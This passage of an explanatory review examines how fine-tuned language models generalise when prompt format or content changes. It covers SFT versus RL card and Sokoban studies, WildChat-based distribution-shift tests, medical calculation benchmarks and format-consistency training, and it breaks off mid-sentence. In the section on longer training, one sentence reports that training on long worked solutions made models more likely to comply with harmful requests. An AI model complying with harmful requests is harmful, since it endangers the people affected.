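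Models with the same training loss could therefore respond differently to u₁. One might follow the new instruction, while another might ignore it and answer as it would under u₀. A third might give its trained answers only when u₀ is present, and otherwise behave much as it did before fine-tuning. Yun and colleagues' chat-trained model came close to this third behavior on school mathematics when they removed its chat template.

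When the line varies in training, a model that ignores it has a higher loss. If the line reads "two years" in half the prompts and "three years" in the other half, and nothing else in the prompt shows which applies, a model that ignores the line can do no better than give each number a probability of ½. Its loss on that word is then log 2, or about 0.69, while a model that copies the number can get close to 0. A model could still learn "two" and "three" as separate cases and fail on "five", but training on many different values makes that kind of memorising harder.

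### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

The argument shows only that a model can ignore a constant instruction. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models under one rule and tested them under another. They compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

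One task, General Points, is a card game. The model receives four cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, V-IRL, the model has to follow directions through city streets. This task uses compass directions in training and commands such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt states the current rule in both tasks.

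Chu and colleagues gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model initial SFT, then continued training with either RL or more SFT, with the same amount of computation for each. On the text version of General Points, more SFT lowered success under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. On the text version of V-IRL, the share of correct steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with more SFT and rose to 91.8% with RL. Random guessing among the permitted commands would probably do better than 1.3%, which suggests that the SFT model was still giving compass directions.

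The results favour RL less than the title suggests. RL gained only 3.5 points on the card game, where the model could revise its answer after feedback from the scoring program. In a separate comparison with equal computation, RL improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten rounds of feedback but by only 0.5 with one. RL failed when it started from the base model without SFT, because the model's long, unstructured responses made it impossible to extract and score an answer. It also failed when it started from a model with too much SFT, because the model kept applying the old rule.

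Chu and colleagues also changed the pictures while keeping the rule. Training on images of black cards lowered the success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 13.7% with SFT and raised it to 41.2% with RL. The instructions stayed the same, so the SFT model can't have done worse because it ignored them. But the card colour had also been constant in training, and the same reasoning applies to any constant part of the input.

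### Sokoban with renamed commands

A model that fails under a new rule may have lost the skill, or it may still have it but apply the old rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a way to distinguish these cases in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on General Points and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

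The Sokoban training set had 3,981 positions from puzzles with one box on a 6 × 6 grid. Each came with the correct next move, and the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". The tests changed either the instructions or the difficulty:

- **New commands:** the prompt renamed the moves with the letters A to D, the numbers 1 to 4, or a mixture of symbols (*, &, 1 and M).
- **Harder puzzles:** the grid grew to 10 × 10, a second box appeared, or both.

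During answer-only SFT, success with the new commands typically rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. Lin and colleagues also measured how often responses used a permitted command, whether or not the move was right. That share started high and fell quickly during training. The models could follow the new names at first, but training on a single set of names eroded that ability.

They then built a "fake" environment, in which the prompt instructs the model to answer with numbers but the scoring program accepts only the original words. A model that follows the prompt scores 0, while one that ignores the new instruction can score as well as it does on ordinary puzzles. Qwen scored 0.93 in the fake environment and 0.98 on ordinary puzzles, and Llama scored 0.90 and 0.92. Both models could still solve the puzzles, but they answered with the original words.

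Lin and colleagues' explanation, the frozen-prompt hypothesis, is that a model trained on one fixed prompt learns to go straight from the varying part of the input (here the puzzle position) to the words used in training. Llama's results on General Points also fit this, with a score of 0.68 in the fake environment and 0.71 on ordinary hands. Qwen's results don't fit, because it scored 0.61 on ordinary hands but only 0.01 in the fake environment. It still solved about a quarter of the hands when face cards counted as 5 or 7, so it was at least partly following the new values, and its lower score on those hands needs another explanation. The hypothesis fits three of the four combinations of model and task.

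A separate experiment supports the idea that fine-tuning erodes an ability the models already had. Lin and colleagues penalized moving the weights away from their original values. With the strongest penalty, Qwen scored between 0.23 and 0.48 on the renamed commands instead of 0, but only 0.84 on ordinary puzzles.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

If the constant prompt causes the failure, varying it should help. Lin and colleagues replaced the four Sokoban commands in each training example with random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. A model could not reliably produce the correct word without using these definitions.

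They also tried training on chain-of-thought data, in which the reference response includes the reasoning steps before the answer. The table shows the proportion of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen solved. Before RL, the RL model had a short round of SFT on chain-of-thought data.

| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes | Fake environment |
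|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Worked reasoning | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0 |
| RL | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0 |

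Varied prompts raised the scores on renamed commands from 0 to between 0.84 and 0.92, and the score in the fake environment fell to 0. But the varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped on puzzles with two boxes, on either grid, but not on the larger grid with one box. Combining the two methods gave the best result on every version with renamed commands or harder puzzles.

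Worked reasoning also improved performance with renamed commands, even though the prompt never changed. This may be because the explanations mention the permitted commands before one is chosen, which would preserve a link between the instructions and the answer. Lin and colleagues don't test this. The link is evidently unreliable, since Qwen scored only 0.22 with the mixed symbols.

General Points can show whether varied prompts solve the problem Chu and colleagues reported. The training prompts assigned various values to the face cards, none above 10. The table again gives Qwen's success rate.

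| Training | Face cards count as 10 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Worked reasoning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The last column uses the same rule as the test by Chu and colleagues. Varied prompts greatly improved performance with the values 5 and 7, but barely changed it with values above 10. Llama shows the same pattern, scoring 0.64 and 0.72 with 5 and 7 after training on varied prompts, but 0.06 with 11, 12 and 13. The test changed the rule and also introduced numbers that never occurred in training. Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts resolve the earlier failures to follow instructions is therefore wrong for this test. Only training on worked reasoning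 enabled the models to handle the new numbers.

### What the renaming experiments support

Renaming a command changes the correct output as well as the prompt's layout. The correct answer for an upward move is "A" under one prompt and "up" under another, so these templates would fail Sadrieh's check for label consistency.

A model that ignores its instructions would still correctly answer "up" after a change of separator or a synonym that leaves the answer unchanged. Ignoring the prompt therefore can't explain the losses that Sun and colleagues found when they reworded instructions without changing the answers. Those losses require the opposite problem, a model whose performance depends on familiar wording. Training with a constant prompt allows both problems. A developer can test whether a model ignores its instructions by changing one so that the right answer changes, and whether it depends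 on familiar wording by rewording an instruction without changing the answer.

The evidence also comes from only two puzzle-like tasks and two base models. Lin and colleagues note that open-ended writing may behave differently.

The reported checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for each training method is the one with the best average over the test scores in the table, excluding the fake environment. This selection somewhat inflates the reported scores. It can't explain a rise from 0 to 0.92, but it matters more for the harder puzzles, where the differences are smaller. When Llama trained on answers alone for 5 passes through the data instead of 15, its score on the larger grid was 0.38 instead of 0.53. That difference of 0.15 is larger than the 0.11 drop in Qwen's score on the same grid with varied prompts, so the drop is not enough to conclude that varied prompts hurt performance on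 harder puzzles.

The claim that SFT can match RL also needs qualifying, because the method still relied on RL. The final models needed only SFT, but Lin and colleagues generated the worked reasoning with a Qwen3-8B model they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, sampling 16 responses to each problem and keeping the correct ones. The RL runs used for comparison were also uneven. With RL, Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but it scored 0.37 on five-card hands of General Points, compared with 0.23 for SFT on worked reasoning with varied prompts.

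### Separate changes to task, length and format

Pretrained models have seen so much text that an experimenter can't be sure a test is new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on an artificial task. Each prompt has a string of letters followed by codes for operations. F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL, F1 and F2, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN. The strictest score requires both strings to be correct.

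Models scored 100% on combinations of operations that they had trained on, 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations, and 0% when the combination included an operation absent from training. The 0% is uninformative because the codes have no meaning outside the training data and the prompt doesn't define them, so no learner could work out what an unknown code does. The Sokoban prompts, by contrast, explain each new command.

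The new combination is a fairer test. One model was trained on F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1, then tested on F2–F2, which applies F2 twice. It always produced the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong final answer. The training prompts varied, but they covered only three combinations, and a model can learn each of those as a separate case. Models learned the new combination quickly once examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data.

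Another result looks like a natural version of the fake environment. Zhao and colleagues trained models only on F1–F2, then prompted them with the codes in the other order. The models always gave the right answer but the wrong intermediate strings. F1 and F2 give the same final result in either order, so a model that ignored the codes and repeated its old procedure would produce this pattern. When the researchers repeated the test with two operations whose order matters, none of the answers was right.

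Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on four letters and 0% on two, three, five or six. They often returned four letters when given five. Length is part of the content here, and it was constant in training, so "process every letter" and "process four letters" would have produced the same loss. Performance improved when Zhao and colleagues grouped the training text in a way that exposed the models to more varied lengths.

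Their format test inserts, deletes or replaces tokens at random. They ran it on small models and on two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, that they had fine-tuned on the letter task. With 5% noise, LLaMA3-8B's score fell from 100% to 32.3% and Qwen3-14B's to 10.0%. At 30% noise, both scores were close to or below 1%.

However, much of this noise changes the content. Deleting a P turns APPL into APL, which is a different question, and deleting an operation code turns a two-step task into a one-step task. The noise did the most damage when it fell on letters and operation codes, and the least when it fell on other tokens, where it was closest to a pure change of format.

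Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average loss on n training examples, R_test is the expected loss on test prompts, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same set of examples. The formula puts an upper limit on the test loss, but it doesn't predict that the loss will rise. It is also uninformative about a completely new format. If every test prompt has a layout that never occurs in training, the two distributions don't overlap and Δ is 1, whether the change is an extra colon or a new language. The bound is then at least 2B, although the loss can never exceed B.

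The larger pretrained models failed in much the same way as the small ones. LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% on new combinations of familiar operations, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. Both were perfect on two-step problems and scored almost nothing on problems with one or three steps. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of one narrow task. This is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can make a large model rigid on that task, but weak evidence for the broader conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is "largely a brittle mirage", because the test doesn't measure reasoning that a model learned from varied text.

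The results on General Points suggest the opposite. After training on worked reasoning, Qwen solved 80% of hands that contained a number from 14 to 19, although none of those numbers had occurred in the fine-tuning data. Qwen had presumably learned to add and multiply such numbers during pretraining, but a model has no comparable way to learn what an undefined code means.

### When training stops too early

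Some apparent failures of SFT may reflect too little training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, its mathematics scores had improved considerably, but its scores in other subjects had risen only slightly or had fallen. This matched earlier reports that SFT generalises poorly.

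When the training continued for eight passes, several of the scores that had fallen recovered and finished above the base model's. Accuracy rose from the base model's 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions. Responses became much longer as the scores fell and shorter again as they recovered.

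Longer training means both more updates and more repetition. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over about 2,500 problems with one pass over about 20,000, using 640 updates of 32 examples in both cases. The repeated passes gave better results on most tests, scoring 59.9% on the science questions against 46.8% for the single pass. Eight passes over all 20,000 problems, with larger batches and the same number of updates, gave even better results.

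The recovery depended on the model and the data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, even late in training. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality left the 14-billion-parameter model below its starting scores on science, programming and IFEval. Training with a high constant learning rate for 16 passes eventually lowered all scores. Training on long worked solutions also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

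These findings mainly concern content mismatch, since the tests move from mathematics to other subjects. They don't suggest that longer training would fix the Sokoban failures, where additional SFT on a constant prompt made the models worse at following new commands. Qwen scored 0 on all three renamings after both 5 and 15 passes. If scores drop on a new subject, an evaluator should check later checkpoints before blaming SFT, but a model that ignores a changed instruction needs different training data.

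Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on Countdown, an arithmetic game similar to General Points, using long worked solutions. The model's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 44.1% to 53.0% on the science questions, but its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 61.3%. Training on one narrow game thus improved reasoning about other content but not instruction following, which is consistent with the separate effects of worked reasoning and varied prompts on Sokoban.

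### Crossing templates with question sets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, varied both the template and the questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small pretrained mathematics model, with RL and no prior SFT, using three prompt formats and four question sets. The formats were the R1 template, which describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons inside special tags; Qwen's own chat template for mathematics; and the bare question. The question sets ranged from 2,000 basic arithmetic problems to a varied collection of 57,000 questions.

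Before RL, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with Qwen's template and 33.1% with the bare question. RL brought all three to about 40% when the question set was suitable. Liu and colleagues conclude that a badly matched template suppresses ability the model already has, and that some of the apparent gain from RL comes from recovering it.

The best choice of training questions depended on the template. Training on a narrow question set lowered the model's final accuracy with the R1 template. With Qwen's template, the best final result came from training on 8,000 grade-school problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model with a well-matched template already reasons well, so easy questions are enough to reinforce this ability, whereas a model with a mismatched template has to learn more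 during RL and needs a wider range of questions.

This is also an interaction between format and content, but unlike in the four-cell comparison, the mismatch is between the template and what the model learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues follow each combination of template and question set through training, but do not report how a model trained with one template performs when it is later used with another. The finding also comes from a single small model that, unusually, responds better to questions without a template, possibly because its pretraining data already contained questions joined to their answers. The Llama and DeepSeek base models they tested were more likely to answer a question, rather than continue the text, when it came in the R1 template.

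## Changes in users and subject matter

In the training experiments, researchers changed the instructions and the task one at a time. Once a company releases a chat assistant, the subject, wording and layout of users' prompts change together. Researchers can measure from chat logs how far prompts drift, but they have a harder time telling which of these changes affects a model.

### Training on one group's prompts and testing on another's

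WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

Seegmiller and Preum used it to build a test called LENS. They took the first prompt and first response from 479,000 English conversations and split them in three ways:

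- **Time:** 12 batches of equal size in order of date, which they call months.
- **User group:** users sorted by when they first appeared (early, medium or late) and how many prompts they sent per day (low, medium or high). IP addresses stand in for users, and eight of the nine groups had enough data.
- **Place:** nine cities, states and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

Each comparison uses two copies of the same base model. For example, one copy is trained on Tokyo prompts and the OpenAI models' responses to them, and the other on California prompts and responses. Both then answer 100 new California prompts, and GPT-4o picks the better response or declares a tie. Seegmiller and Preum call the California copy the "oracle" because its training data comes from the same group as the test prompts.

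Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. The sets contain about 225,000 prompts in total. The study uses 192 pairings of training and test data. Seegmiller and Preum reach the abstract's figure of 4.68 million prompts by counting a set again for every pairing and every base model.

### How MAUVE measures the distance between two sets of prompts

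LENS also measures how much the training prompts differ from the test prompts. Its main measure comes from *MAUVE* (2021), which introduced it to compare machine-written text with human text.

First, a language model converts every prompt into a vector, so that similar prompts get similar vectors. A program then sorts the vectors from both sets into clusters and calculates the share of each set that falls into each cluster. For the coffee company, one cluster might contain 30% of January's prompts and 5% of June's. This produces two lists of shares, P and Q.

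The last step compares both lists with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1. Each mixture gives one point on a curve:

(exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)))

Here, c is a positive constant and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. MAUVE is the area under the curve, which is 1 if P and Q are the same and close to 0 if the two sets share no clusters.

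A high MAUVE score means that two sets of prompts are similar. The prompts in a cluster may share a subject, a template or a language, so MAUVE doesn't separate format from content.

### What the 73% loss rate means

The table gives averages over the three base models. Wins and losses are for the model whose training data differed from the test prompts.

| Split | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Won | Tied |
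|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random | 0.96 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The abstract of the LENS paper reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of head-to-head comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. A response can lose because it is wrong or because it is slightly less detailed. LENS doesn't score either model on its own, so an 88% loss rate could reflect a large difference in quality or a small, consistent one.

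The 73% also combines very different results. In the time splits, the model with older training data won 46% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good.

### Why distance doesn't explain the losses

User groups are the most similar of the three splits by all four measures in LENS, including MAUVE and perplexity, yet their models lost about twice as often as those in the time splits. Perplexity is based on how improbable the test prompts are for the fine-tuned model, and by that measure prompts from another user group were slightly closer to the training data than prompts in a random split.

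MAUVE is more informative within one type of split than across types. In the time splits, the distance and the loss rate both grew as the gap between training and test data widened. The model trained on Tokyo prompts and tested on California ones had a MAUVE of 0.54, unusually high for two places, and a below-average loss rate of 77%. But the time splits also averaged 0.54, and their loss rate was only 44%.

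Part of the discrepancy comes from how LENS defines the oracle. For user groups and places, the oracle trains only on prompts from the test group, while the other model trains on none from that group. For time, the oracle trains on a sample from all months up to and including the test month. If the older model trained on months 0 to 2 and the test month is 5, only about a sixth of the oracle's prompts come from month 5, and half come from months 0 to 2. The two models should therefore perform similarly even if month 5 is unusual, so the 44% can't be compared directly with the 87%.

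The reference answers are another possible cause. GPT-4 produced about 24% of WildChat's conversations overall, but Zhao, Ren and colleagues suspended it from July to October 2023 to save money, and it handled most conversations from January 2024. Neither the LENS paper nor its appendices report which OpenAI model wrote the answers in each group. In the time splits, the oracle always has later data, so for late test months it probably learned from more GPT-4 answers. It could then win more often even if users' prompts had not changed. Test months during the suspension could help check this, because the oracle's extra data then contains only GPT-3.5 answers. If the source of the answers explains the oracle's lead, that lead should shrink or reverse in those months.

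The source of the answers can't explain the average for user groups, because LENS tests every group against every other in both directions (8 × 7 = 56 pairings). Suppose late adopters' answers came mostly from GPT-4 and early adopters' from GPT-3.5. The model trained on late adopters would do better than expected on early adopters' prompts, and the reverse pairing would do worse than expected, so the two effects would roughly cancel out. But models tested on another group's prompts lost in almost every pairing, with a standard deviation of only 4 points across pairings. A general bias in the judge is also an unlikely explanation, since the same judge gave fairly even results in the time splits.

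Training on the test group's own prompts still gives a large advantage, and reused templates may account for some of it. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but prompts that share a long template and differ in a few words would remain. If one user sent hundreds of them, some could end up in the oracle's training set and others in the test set.

Such templates are common in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied a later edition with 4.8 million conversations and counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 shared its first 500 characters. Templated conversations made up 39% of the data. Most of the largest templates appeared in bursts after September 2024, too late to affect LENS. The only exception among the ten largest is a set of rules for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. It is the second most common template and also appears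 among the LENS examples. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, also reports a distinct cluster of Midjourney requests in WildChat.

Even so, 87% to 2% is a surprisingly lopsided result for two copies of a model that differ only in their 10,000 training examples. A useful control would be to train both copies on random samples and repeat the comparison, which should give about equal wins and losses. Seegmiller and Preum measured MAUVE for 72 random pairs but report no loss rates for them. Without this control, LENS is better evidence that training on a group's own prompts helps than of how much it helps.

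### Format and content changed together

Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. In one pair, the earlier prompt asks for sentences with the word "impartial", and the later one is the Midjourney template, which has detailed rules about structure and formatting. In another, the earlier prompt asks for ten short tweets about a beach, and the later one requests headings, bullet points and bold text in an answer about a family in which the father remarries. The later prompts are longer and have more formatting rules, but they also cover different subjects and tasks.

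The other two splits, by user volume and location, have the same problem. A heavy user's template for very short chat replies, with a slot for the message, appears next to a medium-volume user's request for examples of eating disorders to teach in a biochemistry course. A request from Massachusetts for a funny story about a television series appears next to one from Paris to explain a software pipeline. The Paris prompt is in French, although the data was supposed to include only English.

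LENS therefore covers only two of the four combinations of content and format, old content in its old format and new content in its new format. A tester could cover the other two by shortening the Midjourney rules to a one-line request and adding detailed formatting rules to the vocabulary exercise.

The examples also exaggerate the differences. Each pair combines a training prompt from the most typical 10% with a test prompt from the 10% least typical of the training data. This method would produce a contrast even between two random samples of the same data. Seegmiller and Preum describe the analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't establish that prompts in general became longer.

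### How real prompts have changed

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) found a different trend over a longer period. It compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. The later prompts were more indirect and fragmentary, and had fewer markers of politeness. The largest change was a move of 14.9 percentage points away from stating explicitly what the model should do. For the coffee company, "Please explain how to stop my machine leaking" might become "machine leaking".

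Writing a prompt as a fragment is mostly a change of format, as long as the fragment still contains the facts needed for an answer. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much a model can infer. Another possible explanation is that different people were using ChatGPT, or sharing their conversations, in 2025.

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, which let them distinguish changes in people's habits from changes in who was using it. Across all users, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less. Their sentences became 6–10% longer, about a third of the increase across all users. People who joined later behaved differently from the start, and their arrival caused most of the overall trend.

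According to Hicke and Tomlinson, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports similar results for WildChat, where users settle into a way of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations. If the coffee company's customers behave the same way, its prompts will change mainly because new customers arrive. A training set drawn from long-standing customers would miss much of that change, even if it used their latest messages.

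WildChat's users are unusual. Their tasks and subjects resemble those of Copilot's most active users more than those of its occasional ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues add that many WildChat users probably work in information technology, because the service ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The distances LENS measures may therefore be quite different from those in the coffee company's logs.

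Zhao, Ren and colleagues also compare real prompts with public instruction-tuning data. User messages in WildChat average 296 tokens, compared with 20 in Alpaca, whose instructions a language model generated, and 110 in Dolly, whose instructions experts wrote. A few very long messages raise WildChat's average (the standard deviation is 1,609 tokens), and Alpaca and Dolly date from 2023, but the comparison still shows how much training prompts can differ from what people send.

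### Medical calculations as a change of subject

Specialised benchmarks offer a more clearly defined change in subject matter. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations such as dosages and risk scores, and on GSM8K, which covers school mathematics.

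The table gives pass@20, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 20 attempts was correct. "Zero-shot" prompts contain no demonstrations, and "few-shot" prompts contain a few.

| Model | MedCalc, zero-shot | MedCalc, one demonstration | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 70.1 | 79.1 | 97.7 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 60.2 | 76.2 | 67.0 | 97.4 |
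| Llama3-70B, base | 51.7 | 61.6 | 90.8 | 95.4 |
| Llama3-70B, tuned | 44.9 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 63.0 | 79.0 | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, tuned | 65.8 | 74.8 | 69.9 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2, base | 76.2 | 89.4 | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| Kimi-K2, tuned | 70.1 | 74.8 | 67.6 | 95.8 |

The table leaves out the four smaller models because some of their base results look like copying errors. For example, the zero-shot scores of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B are identical to two decimal places in six of the seven MedCalc categories.

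Munjal and colleagues conclude that the gains from instruction tuning don't reliably carry over to a new domain. On MedCalc, the base version outperformed the tuned version for three of the four models without a demonstration, and for all four with one. But without a demonstration, the gap is much larger on GSM8K, which covers a familiar subject. Kimi-K2's tuned version trailed by 31 points on GSM8K and by only 6 on MedCalc. If unfamiliar medical content were the main cause, MedCalc should have the larger gap.

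Eight demonstrations almost closed the gap on GSM8K, which suggests that the tuned models had the necessary skills and that the form of the prompt mattered. On MedCalc, one demonstration narrowed the gap for Qwen3-14B from 10 points to 3, but widened it for Kimi-K2 from 6 to 15 and for Llama3-70B from 7 to 19.

The two versions also generated their attempts differently. The base models began each of their 20 attempts with a different first token, while the tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that many of their 20 attempts were probably almost identical. Pass@20 scores benefit from variety. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, 20 independent attempts have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of including a correct one, compared with 20% for 20 copies of the same attempt.

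One result suggests that the difference in sampling matters a great deal. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, scored 93% on MedCalc's diagnosis problems, while the tuned version of Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 68%. The smaller model's higher score is more plausibly due to a wide spread of guesses than to greater medical skill. The tuned models also had to return their answers in JSON, whereas a separate model extracted the base models' answers from free text. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

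The tuned models' own scores are easier to interpret. Asking them to think step by step raised Kimi-K2's score on the same MedCalc questions from 38.0% to 70.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 40.9% to 65.8%. These gains are several times larger than the zero-shot gaps between the tuned and base versions, so a comparison across subjects has to use the same instruction wording.

Munjal and colleagues also tested the tuned models on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters Math-500 problems so that they look similar but the usual solution no longer works. This test comes closer to changing content alone. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 78.0% to 39.8% with one marking program, but only from 84.4% to 68.1% with another. As with the vacuum-cleaner questions, some of the drop may be due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

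## Training methods that make models less dependent on format

Developers can handle changes in users' wording by converting each prompt to a format used in the model's training, or by training the model to depend less on format. Most of the methods below date from 2022 to 2024, and their inventors reported clear gains, but comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are less favourable to the more complicated methods.

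### Converting prompts to one format

Instructions differ in style across public instruction-tuning collections. One collection may define a summarization task in several full sentences, while another uses only the keyword "Summarize:". In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) converted instructions from one style to another by prompting GPT-3.5 with a few hand-written pairs, each with the same task in both styles, followed by the instruction to convert.

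They tested conversion at two points. At test time, software converts each new prompt to the one format the model has already learned. The coffee company would do this by rewriting chat messages as web forms. Before training, developers who merge several collections convert them all to the format the test prompts already use.

The target format has a task definition and a worked example. It came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of about 1,600 tasks. The table gives the average percentage of a T5 model's answers that exactly matched the reference. The two columns use different test sets, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

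| Conversion method | Converting test prompts | Converting training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 38.2 |
| Hand-written rules | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3 | 38.7 |

The rules copy whatever information fits the target format and leave the other fields blank. At test time, they produced most of the improvement. GPT-3.5's 2-point advantage came mainly from CrossFit, a collection with little more than keywords, so a rule has almost nothing to copy. Liang and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as slightly better than the rules on training data, but the averages don't support this.

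The 30-point gain at test time probably overstates the effect of layout. The conversion rules fill the worked-example field with random examples from the source collection, so conversion also adds demonstrations that can show the model what an answer should look like. A fairer comparison would add the same demonstrations to the unconverted prompts.

Automatic conversion can also change a prompt's meaning. In one converted prompt, a "negative example", which should show a wrong answer, comes with an explanation of why the answer is right. To reduce such errors, Liang and colleagues sampled up to 32 conversions and kept the one for which a second model, GPT-J, gave the highest probability to the known answer to a worked example. Scores at test time rose as they sampled more conversions. They also trained GPT-J on about 3,000 examples to do the conversion, and it came within 0.3 points of GPT-3.5.

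None of the test tasks appeared in training, so conversion helped with new content in a new format. Liang and colleagues don't report results for familiar tasks in a new format, which would show whether the benefit depends on the content. The method also requires knowing the training format, which is rarely public.

### Penalising different answers to equivalent instructions

Conversion leaves the model unchanged. Sun and colleagues tried to make models respond the same way to equivalent instructions by training only a soft prompt. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the instructions for about 1,000 training examples, and added a loss term based on the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities under the original instruction and under a paraphrase. If the coffee assistant gives "descale" a probability of 0.6 as the next word after a web form and 0.2 after an equivalent chat message, the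 added term is positive, and training reduces it by bringing the two distributions closer together.

Training a soft prompt with the added term raised accuracy on BIG-bench Lite with unseen instructions from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca-7B and from 51.9% to 53.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5. The gap between seen and unseen instructions shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3 for Alpaca and from 4.2 to 2.2 for Flan-T5. A soft prompt trained on the same paraphrases without the term changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so the term was responsible for most of the gain. Updating all the weights instead of a soft prompt lowered Flan-T5's accuracy to 43.1%, even with the term.

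The paraphrased examples came from the models' instruction-tuning collections, and the tests used MMLU and BIG-bench Lite. With instructions the models had seen, the method changed average accuracy on these benchmarks by between −0.2 and +0.5 points. It therefore reduced the accuracy lost to unfamiliar wording without making the models noticeably better at the test tasks.

### Aligning internal representations

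Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, applied a similar idea to the model's internal representations. Their method, CoIN, adds this loss to the usual SFT loss:

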